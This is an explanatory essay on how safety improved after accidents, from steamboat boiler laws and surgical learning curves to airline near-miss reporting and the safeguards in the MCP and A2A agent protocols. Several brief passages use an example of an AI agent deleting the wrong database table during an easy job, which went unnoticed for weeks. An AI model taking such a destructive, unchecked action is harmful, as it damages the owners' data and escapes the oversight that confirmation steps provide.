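Here *age* is the average age of the fleet, *load* stands for how crowded the boats were, and *law* is 0 up to 1852 and 1 from 1853. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the explosion rate, the law multiplies the rate by e^(−1.049), or 0.35, which means about 65% fewer explosions, other things equal. The 95% range for this reduction is wide, roughly 34% to 81%.

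A similar variable for the 1838 law was never statistically significant. The 1852 effect was not significant when its start was moved to 1848 or 1850, and it was weaker when its start was moved to 1854 or 1856. This is what one would expect if something changed around the start of 1853.

Extending the pre-law trend forward gives an estimate of what would have happened without the law. The projected rate for 1853 was 0.0095, and the actual rate was 0.0022. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 0.0037, while the actual rate was again 0.0022. Over the eight years, the projection implies about 130 explosions, compared with the 47 that occurred. On the same trend, the rate would have fallen to its actual 1853 level in about 1864, so the law brought that level of safety forward by roughly eleven years. This is a large benefit, but the estimate depends on projecting a trend eight years or more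 beyond the data.

Person-miles are also a slightly odd unit for boiler safety. If a boat carries twice as many passengers with the same boilers, its rate per person-mile halves although the boilers are no safer. Dividing explosions by the size of the fleet avoids this, and the authors' own data on tonnage make it easy to do:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Explosions per year per 100,000 tons |
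|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–32 | 36 | 275 | 36 | 20 |
| 1833–38 | 59 | 719 | 23 | 18 |
| 1839–44 | 48 | 366 | 10 | 9 |
| 1845–52 | 103 | 1,191 | 9 | 10 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2 | 3 |

Measured by tonnage, the two big improvements come just after the two laws, with little steady progress in between. Tonnage is also a biased measure because boats ran on more days each year over time, so the true improvement was probably greater than the last column shows. Still, the earlier trend looks less smooth than it does in the paper's summary.

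The halving after 1838 is some evidence against the finding that the first law did nothing. The law may have had an effect that 36 yearly observations cannot separate from the trend. Or operators may have become more familiar with the western steamboat engine, which had reached its standard form by the end of the 1830s.

The fall after 1852 is the best-supported result because it appears on both measures and lasted eight years. Explosions became rarer, but they killed about 12 people each on average, both before and after 1852.

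The paper is a first draft and has some mistakes. The rates for 1854 and 1856 differ slightly between two of its tables. It also reports a result of 5.31 for a Chow test, which checks whether the relationship between the variables changed after the law, but its printed inputs give about 3.9. The conclusion still holds because both values exceed the critical value of 2.71, though the post-law part of the test uses only nine years of data.

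It is also impossible to tell which part of the law worked, because most of its rules took effect on the same day. Langlois and colleagues particularly credit the water-pressure test. The pressure limit is a weaker candidate because, as Bernhardt reports, boats usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds per square inch, and inspectors were satisfied if they could keep them to 170.

Some supporters of the new steamboat law declared success very early. In August 1853 an engineer who had campaigned for it wrote in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since January. Langlois and colleagues report only ten deaths from boiler explosions among passengers and crew in 1853, but 114 in 1854.

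### Experiments that took years to reach the rivers

In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Historians generally consider this funding the first federal grant for scientific research.

The researchers built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one. The glass one let them compare the true water level with the gauge reading. They also burst boilers in a quarry outside the city. Another group measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

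The work disproved several popular theories about boiler explosions. The researchers found that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen and then explode, as some engineers believed it did. Adding water to a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, though others believed the water would flash into more steam and burst the boiler. A test boiler also exploded when the researchers raised the pressure slowly, although many western steamboat men thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion.

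The Institute reported on explosions in 1836 but printed only 500 copies, apart from instalments in its own journal. Few people working on the rivers knew of the results until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

Some engineers still weren't interested in reading about boiler explosions. In December 1850 the *Knoxville* exploded at New Orleans. The captain of a nearby boat said that a boy had offered the *Knoxville*'s engineer a pamphlet on the subject that day, and that the engineer had replied that he understood his business and had no use for such books.

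Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their evidence is weak. Their equation has no measure of research, and the rate per person-mile had already fallen by about 86% between 1825 and 1848, before the findings circulated widely. Small improvements by mechanics and crews seem a better explanation for most of that decline. For example, Langlois and colleagues cite the historian Louis Hunter on changes in boiler design that cut cleaning time from six hours to three and let crews clean after every other trip instead of every trip.

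### The Evans safety guard

Laboratory research led directly to one compulsory device, and many of the engineers who had to use it hated it. The 1852 law required high-pressure boilers to contain a metal alloy that would melt and let steam escape if the boiler became too hot. France already used such alloys. The Franklin Institute had found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out and change the melting point, so it proposed shielding the alloy inside a tube. Cadwallader Evans, an inventor in Pittsburgh, built a "safety guard" this way. In 1854 the supervising inspectors passed a resolution that in practice required it.

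That autumn, two associations of steamboat engineers sent in objections. The engineers of Wheeling, Virginia, reported that once the alloy had melted and set, it needed more heat to melt again, so the next warning would come late. The St. Louis association, which represented 280 engineers, argued that chemists could not yet predict an alloy's melting point and that small impurities would change it. They also objected to Evans's monopoly and to the suggestion that licensed engineers needed a machine to check their work.

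The evidence on whether the guards worked is poor. A Treasury official named Gouge noted that only four of the hundreds of boilers with guards had exploded, two of them with the guard tied down, but he gave no rate for boilers without guards. The supervising inspector at St. Louis replied that every high-pressure passenger boiler to explode in the West in four years had been fitted with a guard. But if nearly all boats carried guards, nearly all exploded boilers would have had them whether or not they helped.

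Tampering makes the record even harder to interpret. Some engineers wired down their safety guards, perhaps because the alloy in them was unreliable or because they wanted to run at higher pressure. One engineer swore that the St. Louis inspector had told him to fill the guard with lead, but the inspector denied it. By comparison, Google's developers avoided a review by renaming their launches, but they did not disable the review itself.

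By 1859 several supervising inspectors wanted to drop the requirement for alloy guards. The Treasury Secretary told them they had no power to repeal a law of Congress, and invited them to submit a report if they thought the alloys useless. The guards disappeared in the early 1860s anyway, and in 1871 a revised law allowed simple tin plugs.

Congress required a particular technique by law before anyone had shown that it worked on the rivers. The engineers had relevant experience, but they also had an interest in avoiding supervision, and nobody ran a trial that could have shown which of their objections were sound.

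### Factory boilers, insurers and the ASME code

The 1852 law applied only to steamboats carrying passengers, and it exempted ferries and tugs. Railroads and factories could still use boilers without federal inspection.

Britain relied heavily on private inspection for factory boilers. In 1854 a group in Manchester founded an association that inspected its members' boilers for a fee, and insurance companies soon entered the same business. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the model to the United States in 1866. An insurer that pays for explosions has a good reason to inspect carefully, unlike the inspectors of 1838, who depended on fees from the owners they were judging. But private inspection covers only owners who sign up, and the most careless may be the least likely to.

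In 1882, the British Parliament required owners to report boiler explosions and gave the Board of Trade power to investigate them, which created a public record. Parliament did not make regular inspection of factory boilers compulsory until 1901, so much of Britain's practice developed before that requirement.

According to Leveson's *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), by 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people a year in Britain and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice the population, which explains only a small part of the gap. A fair comparison would also need the number of boilers in each country and their operating pressures.

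In March 1905, a boiler explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law two years later. Other states and cities wrote different rules, so a boiler could be legal in one place and illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) responded with a uniform boiler code, probably partly because manufacturers wanted to sell the same boiler everywhere. Its first edition is dated 1914, more than a century after the first high-pressure engines.

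### How far the comparison with software goes

Leveson, a specialist in software safety, wrote a paper that used this history as a warning about computers. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) reprinted it almost thirty years later. The paper's main parallel is that boilers improved more slowly than the engines they supplied, just as software engineering fell behind computer hardware. In both cases designers added safety devices without understanding the causes of accidents, expected operators to be careful and well trained, and then blamed them when something went wrong.

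Leveson gives an example close to the present problem. An airline with an excellent maintenance record introduced a computer system that made decisions for its maintenance staff. The quality of the work fell because the staff stopped taking responsibility. It rose again after the airline limited the system to giving information when someone asked for it.

Leveson advised keeping systems simple and adding complexity slowly as experience accumulates. The first computerised shutdown system for a Canadian nuclear plant had about 6,000 lines of code and handled only shutdown. A British system then under review had 100,000 lines and combined shutdown with ordinary control, which made it much harder to check. Leveson also warned that standards can lock in the wrong method. The Evans guard is a good example, although the paper doesn't mention it.

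The paper's history is less reliable than its engineering. It relies on Burke and credits the 1852 law with correcting the problem on steamboats. It leaves out the fall in risk per mile before the law, which Langlois and colleagues reported two years after the paper was published.

Software also differs from boilers in a way that matters to anyone hoping to copy the boiler laws. The water-pressure test works because a boiler that holds 165 pounds of pressure will also hold 110 on the same day. Success at a hard task gives no such assurance about software on easier ones. An agent that repairs a difficult network fault may still delete the wrong table during an easy job.

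Boilers also corrode, and each develops its own cracks, so it makes sense to inspect them every year. Copies of a program don't wear out, but they share the same faults. A bad update can affect thousands of companies in an afternoon, though a good one can fix the problem just as quickly.

Steamboat engines also changed more slowly than agents, whose underlying models may change several times a year. By 1852 western engineers had spent more than a decade with essentially the same kind of engine, so a lesson learned on one boat was still useful on another several years later.

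Finally, a boiler explosion was very hard to miss, whereas the online shop's finance team took ten weeks to notice its missing table. Newspapers reported explosions even when no law required it, so economists in the 1990s could still count them.

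## Studies of learning in airlines, rocket launches and surgery

The steamboat figures are yearly explosion rates for a whole fleet, so they cannot show whether any one crew became safer with practice. Later researchers followed individual surgeons, airlines and launch organisations, and several reported that experience lowers failure rates a lot. Some results are less solid than they look, because a common method of measuring learning also produces apparent learning from random numbers.

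### A surgeon's first fifty operations

Surgeons began removing gallbladders by keyhole surgery in the late 1980s. The surgeon inserts a camera and long instruments through small openings and works from a flat video image, without touching the tissue by hand. Surgeons adopted the operation rapidly despite a lack of evidence that it was safe, according to Gibbs and Auerbach in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, a chapter of a US government review of patient safety. Patients recovered much faster than they did from open surgery, but more of them suffered damage to the bile duct, the tube that carries bile from the liver to the gut.

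Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied 55 members of the Southern Surgeons Club, who had done 8,839 keyhole gallbladder removals and caused 15 bile duct injuries. In a regression analysis, the surgeon's experience with the operation was the only significant predictor of an injury. From this regression, they estimated the risk at 1.7% for a surgeon's first case and 0.17% for the fiftieth.

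They also reported that 90% of the injuries came within a surgeon's first 30 cases. This can't be an exact count of the 15 injuries, because 13 would be 87% and 14 would be 93%. Gibbs and Auerbach describe the 90% figure as a prediction.

Suppose the risk follows a power-law learning curve through the two modelled values, 1.7% at the first case and a tenth of that at the 50th. Then 50⁻ᵇ = 0.1, and b is about 0.59. Each doubling of cases would cut the risk by about a third, to 1.1% at the second case, 0.75% at the fourth and 0.5% at the eighth. By comparison, Wright's airframes needed 21% less labour with each doubling of the number built.

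This curve is only an illustration, and it fits the rest of the study badly. The surgeons averaged about 160 operations each. Over that many operations, the curve would put fewer than half of the injuries in the first 30, whereas the study found 90%. The real risk probably stayed higher than the curve shows for the first few dozen operations and then fell further. But 42 of the 55 surgeons caused no injuries, and 15 injuries are too few to establish the curve's shape with much confidence.

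Larger surveys also found lower injury rates with more experience. *Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Deziel, Millikan and colleagues, 1993) collected reports on 77,604 operations from the heads of surgery departments. The injury rate was 0.6%, more than three times the rate in the Southern Surgeons Club, and it was lower at hospitals that had done more than 100 cases. Gibbs and Auerbach also cite a Belgian survey in which the rate was 1.3% for surgeons with fewer than 50 cases and 0.35% afterwards, a large fall, by a factor of about four, but well short of ten.

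Better training can prevent some of the early injuries. In a Japanese study that Gibbs and Auerbach describe, eight surgeons did ten supervised operations as part of their training, while another eight had only two observed sessions. Over the next 21 months, the first group had major complications in 0.5% of operations and the second group in 2%. The study was small and relied on surgeons to report their own complications, but it is one of the few studies of learning that compare two ways of preparing people for the same new technique.

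Skill at keyhole gallbladder removal did not carry over well to other keyhole operations. Surgeons needed about 15 to 20 cases to become proficient at it. When they moved on to a keyhole operation for acid reflux, they needed another 25 to 30, although most of them already had basic keyhole skills.

### Injuries that practice did not prevent

Experienced surgeons kept injuring bile ducts too. Archer and colleagues (2001), in *Bile duct injury during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, sent an anonymous questionnaire to 3,657 American surgeons, and 45% replied. The older surgeons had learned the operation after their specialist training, and the younger ones during it. After adjusting for the number of operations, Archer and colleagues found that the older group was 39% more likely to report at least one injury.

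Learning the operation during training mainly reduced injuries in surgeons' early cases. In the older group, 40% of injuries happened in a surgeon's first 50 cases, compared with 22% in the younger group. In both groups, however, nearly a third of injuries happened after the surgeon's 200th case. Archer and colleagues concluded that at least a third of injuries were not due to inexperience and might come from basic errors in technique.

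That conclusion is a bit too strong, because a share of injuries is not a rate. The older surgeons had been in practice for nearly 14 years on average, so most of their operations may have come after the 200th. If 70% of the operations but only 30% of the injuries came after that point, the injury rate had fallen by more than four-fifths. The survey is better evidence that, even with more practice of the same technique, the risk levels off above zero, at a level represented by the constant c in the accident curve that would fit Perrow's theory.

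The technique had a known weakness. Many surgeons followed the gallbladder down to where it narrows and assumed that the tube there was the gallbladder's own small duct, which they have to cut. In a patient with inflammation, the main bile duct can look just like it. A surgeon who has done 500 operations can confuse the two as confidently as a beginner.

In 1995, Steven Strasberg and colleagues proposed a check called the *critical view of safety*. The surgeon clears away the fat and scar tissue, separates the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and cuts nothing until exactly two structures are visible entering the gallbladder. A surgeon who cannot get this view should change the plan, for example by taking out only part of the gallbladder.

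Surgical societies took a long time to issue joint official advice on the check. An American society of keyhole surgeons set up a task force on bile duct injuries in 2014. In October 2018, five surgical societies met in Boston to vote on a guideline, which Brunt, Deziel and colleagues wrote up. The guideline suggests using the critical view, but only on the basis of expert opinion, because the group found no good study directly comparing it with other methods.

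The indirect evidence is encouraging but has obvious problems. Four studies with 5,446 patients gave a pooled injury rate of 2 in a million with the critical view, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 with the older technique. That is far too few operations to establish a rate of 2 in a million. Even if there had been no injuries, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the injury rate at about 1 in 1,800. The group also judged the comparison to be at high risk of bias because the two sets of patients may have differed.

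Brunt and colleagues also cite a review of 528 injuries treated at a hospital in Amsterdam. The operation notes recorded the critical view in only 33 of them. Surgeons probably find the view hardest to get in badly inflamed patients, who are in more danger with any method, so this is weaker support for the check than it looks.

A trial could separate the two explanations, but it would need about 31,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.15%. Some thirty years after the operation was introduced, Brunt and colleagues put the rate of major injuries at 0.15% to 0.36%, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% in the era of open surgery. Most patients are still better off with the newer operation, which may partly explain why surgeons did not wait for stronger evidence on how to do it safely.

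### Airlines with varied accidents

American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s and 3.8 in the early 1980s. Most other large US airlines improved too. Aircraft, airports and air traffic control also got better over those years, so the decline does not show how much the airlines learned from their own experience.

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) compares US airlines to examine whether they learn more when their accidents and lesser incidents have many different causes or when the same cause keeps coming back. The study covers 310 airlines from 1983 to 1997 and 1,346 of these events, using the records of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

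Some accidents had only one cause. In 1995 a Delta flight attendant was seriously injured in turbulence after failing to sit down when the pilot gave a warning. A Southwest accident in 1997 had six causes. Birds flew into an engine, the pilot rejected the take-off improperly, and a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, talking to the other attendants or locating the suspected fire, which did not exist. The airline had also failed to give all its crews joint training.

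Two coders sorted the causes into 23 categories. Haunschild and Sullivan then measured variety with an entropy index:

variety = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of causes that fall in category i. An airline scores 0 if all its causes are of one type, and ln 4, or 1.39, if they split evenly among four types. The researchers combined the scores for the previous three years, giving older years less weight, and tested whether the combined score predicted the number of events per 100,000 departures.

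Airlines whose past events had more varied causes had fewer events afterwards. The average was about 4 events per 100,000 departures, and a one-standard-deviation increase in variety across events was associated with 1.7 fewer. A larger number of recent events also seemed to reduce later ones, but that effect was no longer significant once the equation included variety across events. Repeated experience of one cause did not reduce later events with that cause, except in simple accidents that had only one cause.

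An executive whose airline had two accidents within a year gave the researchers a possible explanation. In one accident, a pilot had taken off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics had forgotten to put covers back on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked closely and found that the pilot and the mechanics had all been hurrying to get the plane away on time. After either accident alone, the airline could easily have blamed one careless person and looked no further. The statistics are consistent with this explanation, but they cannot rule out that pilots themselves learned more from varied accidents.

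Haunschild and Sullivan also split the airlines by how many types of aircraft they flew. Variety in their accidents helped only the specialists, which flew few types. The specialists averaged 7.4 events per 100,000 departures, compared with 2.8 for the generalists. The generalists' rates fell instead as the whole industry flew more miles, and the researchers suggest that these carriers are more likely to have departments that study everyone's accidents. That may be right, but total industry miles only go up, so this measure also reflects better aircraft and stricter rules. The generalists' accidents were also much more varied already, so they may have had nothing left to learn from a little more variety.

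Variety is hard to separate from the number of events in these data, since an airline with one accident has little chance to show variety. The correlation between the two was 0.82. About a third of the yearly observations had no variety score because the airline had no event in the previous three years. The researchers used a standard statistical correction for leaving these observations out.

### Near misses that look like successes

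Serious accidents at large airlines are now too rare for airlines to learn much from them, so further improvement depends on learning from near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, tested whether US airlines do this, using data from 1990 to 2007 and a regression suited to counts of rare events. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other companies. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those with no clear sign of serious danger.

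A press release about the study, republished by 50SKYSHADES as *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, describes a risk that went unnoticed in this way. In March 2000 a Southwest flight came in steep and fast at Burbank, California, ran off the runway, broke through a 14-foot metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. Earlier approaches of that sort had ended safely and looked like successes, but it might have been better to count some of them as near misses.

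Even when operators do count near misses, they may not know what the numbers mean. The release cites a month of surveillance data from four airports. Memphis had 5 cases in which aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, out of 16,433 encounters. Atlanta had 21 out of 253,360, a rate less than a third as high. Memphis might have been more dangerous, or its controllers might have been good at moving planes close together. (The release also says that near-collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis. On its own figures, Atlanta's rate was about 11% lower.)

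Part of the difficulty is psychological. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and a colleague showing that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen then underestimate the danger and take more risks. Managers may be able to counteract this. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of faults on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, in which the agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety. But leaders probably stress safety most after something has gone badly wrong, when staff would be more alert anyway.

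### Success and failure in rocket launches

Rocket launches seem well suited to comparing learning from success with learning from failure, because launch failures are fairly common and hard to hide. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied government and commercial launch organisations in *Failing to Learn?*. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

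Madsen and Desai estimated how the chance of failure changed with an organisation's past successes and failures. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail again, while past successes made little difference. They also estimated how quickly each kind of experience loses its value. After a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, knowledge from a failure would halve in six years and knowledge from a success in about eight months.

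Two space shuttle flights illustrate the difference. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam came off during the launch of *Atlantis* and damaged a booster rocket. The mission went well, and University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports little follow-up. In January 2003 foam came off again during the launch of *Columbia*, and this time the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business.

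It is a memorable story and the conclusion is plausible. Unfortunately, the statistics behind it are of a type that has a serious flaw.

### How random numbers can look like learning

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, examined the equation that many of these studies use in one form or another:

failure = α + β₁ × (successes so far) + β₂ × (failures so far) + error

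Researchers usually read a negative β₂ as a sign that organisations learn from failure. To test this, Bennett and Snyder generated random outcomes with a constant 1% chance of failure, so the data contained no learning. Fitting the equation to these data still gave a significant negative β₂.

One reason is simple arithmetic. Take eight attempts, in which the fourth and the eighth fail:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
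|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Failures so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome | success | success | success | failure | success | success | success | failure |

The failure rate is one in four in the first half and one in four in the second half, so there has been no improvement. But look only at the attempts with no earlier failures. They are a run of successes that ends in a failure, and it has to end that way, because the failure is what moves the count from 0 to 1. The attempts with one earlier failure follow the same pattern. Within each run, the failure always comes when the number of successes is highest, so the fitted equation makes successes look dangerous. Something then has to bring the predicted risk back down at the start of the next run, and the only thing that has changed is that there has been one more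 failure. For these eight attempts, the best fit is

failure = −0.2 + 0.3 × (successes so far) − 0.9 × (failures so far)

Taken at face value, each failure cuts the risk of another by 90 percentage points.

The other reason is that the usual test for statistical significance doesn't work on running totals. Researchers usually call a result significant if its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above 1.96 or below −1.96, since that should happen by chance only 5% of the time. This rule assumes that the effect of any one random event fades, but in a running total, bad luck at the start stays in every later value. In Bennett and Snyder's random data, the t-statistic passed one of these thresholds about half the time or more.

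They then showed how much this matters in real medical records. They took 41,704 liver transplants at 99 American centres and replaced the true outcomes with random deaths at the true overall rate, repeating this 1,000 times. On average, the usual equation indicated that past deaths made later ones much less likely. With the true outcomes, the estimated effect was about half as large. A researcher unaware of the problem could have published that result as strong evidence that transplant centres learn from their failures.

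Bennett and Snyder recommend dropping the running totals and instead testing whether a failure in the last few attempts changes the chance of failure in the next one, leaving out successes. On random data, this method correctly showed no learning on average. When they built a small amount of short-lived learning into the data, it gave the right answer.

A study of 111,619 transplants from 1989 to 2011 found no direct evidence of learning. If the previous patient at a centre had died within a day of the operation, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher, on a base of about 1.1%. The margin of error runs from almost zero to about 1.5 points. Earlier deaths, up to ten transplants back, generally made no difference. Perhaps some centres were going through a bad period, with tired staff or sicker patients than the records show.

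This is fairly weak evidence that transplant centres do not learn. Transplants were about nine days apart on average, so ten of them cover only three months, and a hospital might take longer than that to investigate a death and change a procedure. The records identify centres but not surgeons. The equation also removes any improvement that all centres share in a given year, so it would miss a lesson that spread quickly across the country.

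### Which results survive

Bennett and Snyder did not rerun the earlier studies, and they say they have not necessarily refuted them. But their analysis makes some results much more doubtful than others.

The evidence for the surgical learning curve is good. Moore and Bennett (not the Bennett of Bennett and Snyder) related injuries to a surgeon's experience with the operation, without splitting it into successes and failures. When 99% of attempts succeed, the number of past successes is nearly the same as the total number of past attempts. Bennett and Snyder entered only past successes into their equation and correctly found no effect in random data. The surgical result still has ordinary weaknesses, such as the small number of injuries.

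The launch study is the most vulnerable to these problems. It separates past successes from past failures and reports that organisations learn more from failures, which is roughly the result the equation produces from random numbers. Madsen and Desai did give older experience less weight, which should reduce the problem with the significance test but does not obviously fix the arithmetic. However, Bennett and Snyder mention a 2013 study of heart surgeons by Staats and Gino that used a similar equation and got almost the opposite result. It found that surgeons improved after their own successes and got worse after their own failures, so the flaw does not determine every result. Even so, the exact figures of 89% and 34% deserve very little weight.

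The airline results fall in between. Bennett and Snyder list Haunschild and Sullivan's study among those with a similar equation, but that study counted only the last three years, which is close to the recommended fix, and its main finding is about the variety of causes, not the number of accidents. A smaller version of the problem may remain, because both airline studies compared airlines with their own averages in at least some tests. A bad year is above an airline's average by definition, so its other years must average below it, and the airline can seem to improve after a bad year even if nothing has changed. This probably matters less for near misses if they are used to predict a different kind of event.

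Researchers who interview people and watch them work tend to be more pessimistic than those who use statistics. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of failures in their organisations truly deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted that people treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Staff in such places have good reason not to report failures, which keeps others from learning from them.

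### Passing lessons between operators

In December 1974 a TWA flight descended too early on its way into Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no routine way to warn TWA's.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's staff remove the names, look for hazards and send out warnings. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

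NASA's incident reporting system clearly helps detect incidents. FAA officials told congressional investigators that they would not otherwise know about 95% of the incidents that reach them through this system and a related one that airlines run, according to the nonprofit newsroom InvestigateWest. Its effect on accidents is much harder to establish. NASA and the FAA both warn against drawing formal statistical conclusions from the reports, because reporting is voluntary. Hospitals have the same difficulty. As'ad (2026) points out in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* that when near-miss reports rise, managers cannot tell whether safety is getting worse or staff are reporting more.

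Collecting reports is also not enough if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. *Flying* magazine reports that commercial planes and helicopters had had more than 15,000 near misses there since October 2021, 85 of them extremely close. After a plane came within 200 feet of a helicopter in an earlier incident, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

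The NTSB's accident investigators reached a similar view. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters but did not analyse them properly or act in time. The dispute continued after the crash, and Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*, that the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses inadequate.

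American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had repeated a mistake from Davis-Besse that nobody had told them about. The institute collects reports of events at each plant, picks out the important ones and sends recommendations to all the companies. Teams that include staff from other plants regularly visit each plant and check, among other things, whether it has carried out the recommendations. The institute also grades each plant, and the grades affect what the owner pays for insurance, so companies have a financial reason to take the visits seriously, as factory owners did with inspections by boiler insurers.

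Unplanned reactor shutdowns became far less common in the United States over the next two decades, which is consistent with this having worked. But the government regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the country belongs to the institute, so there are no non-members for comparison.

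## What agent protocols and official guidance specify

Operators can learn a safety lesson from a written standard without having an accident themselves, as factories eventually did from the boiler code. Agents already have two widely used protocols and a growing amount of official advice. These documents are dated, so they show fairly precisely when each safeguard was added, but not whether anyone follows it.

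### Two protocols and when their safeguards arrived

In November 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. By December 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) project counted more than 97 million downloads a month of its developer kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million a month by July 2026. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same software again each time they build a program, but the growth is hard to dispute. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), the analyst firm RedMonk estimates that MCP became widely known in 13 weeks, while the popular software tool Docker took about 13 months.

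Competitors also agreed to share control of MCP. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation that it had set up with Block and OpenAI (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). The new foundation sits under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects.

MCP has had five specifications. The Model Context Protocol (2024) text came first, and the project's lists of changes for March 2025, June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026 record what each revision added:

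| Specification | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Principles of user consent and privacy, which the protocol cannot enforce |
| March 2025 | A framework for authorisation; labels such as "destructive" for tools |
| June 2025 | Access tokens tied to one server; a page of security advice; a way for servers to ask the user a question |
| November 2025 | Permissions that a client can request step by step |
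| July 2026 | Stricter login checks; a redesigned way to ask for confirmation during a call; standard labels for tracing a call across systems |

The rules for granting a program access (authorisation) came less than five months after the first specification. By comparison, 35 years passed between the proposal for pressure tests on steamboats and the law requiring them.

Some later changes to the Model Context Protocol came from learning by using. The November 2025 revision included an experimental feature for long-running tasks. Early users found that it did not specify when to retry a task after a temporary failure or how long to keep the results. In their March 2026 roadmap, the maintainers called fixing these gaps a kind of improvement that is possible only after deployment. They redesigned the feature that July.

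*Agent2Agent* (A2A) lets one agent find another and hand it a task. Google announced it on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that August. The first stable version followed in March 2026 and added cryptographic signatures to "agent cards", the descriptions that agents publish of what they can do. After one year, A2A had more than 150 supporting organizations, according to Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). In August 2026 it joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, according to that foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

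### One tool call, step by step

In MCP, the *host* is the application that runs the language model, the *client* is a connector inside it, and the *server* is a program that offers tools. Suppose the online shop has put a server in front of its database and that one of the tools is called `delete_table`. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), deleting the old orders would go like this:

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it accepts.
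2. The model reads these descriptions, chooses `delete_table` and fills in the name of the table.
3. The client should show the details to a person, who can refuse.
4. The client sends the request.
5. The server must check that the arguments are valid and that the caller has access.
6. The server may pause to ask for more information, such as a confirmation.
7. The server deletes the table and returns a result, or an error message if the deletion fails.
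8. The client passes the result to the model and should keep a log.

Without its housekeeping fields, the request in step 4 is very short:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_table",
            "arguments": {"table": "old_orders"}}}
```

MCP has no standard field for whether the data is the production copy, who owns it or whether a backup exists. The shop could add these as extra arguments, but then the model would fill them in and could get them wrong.

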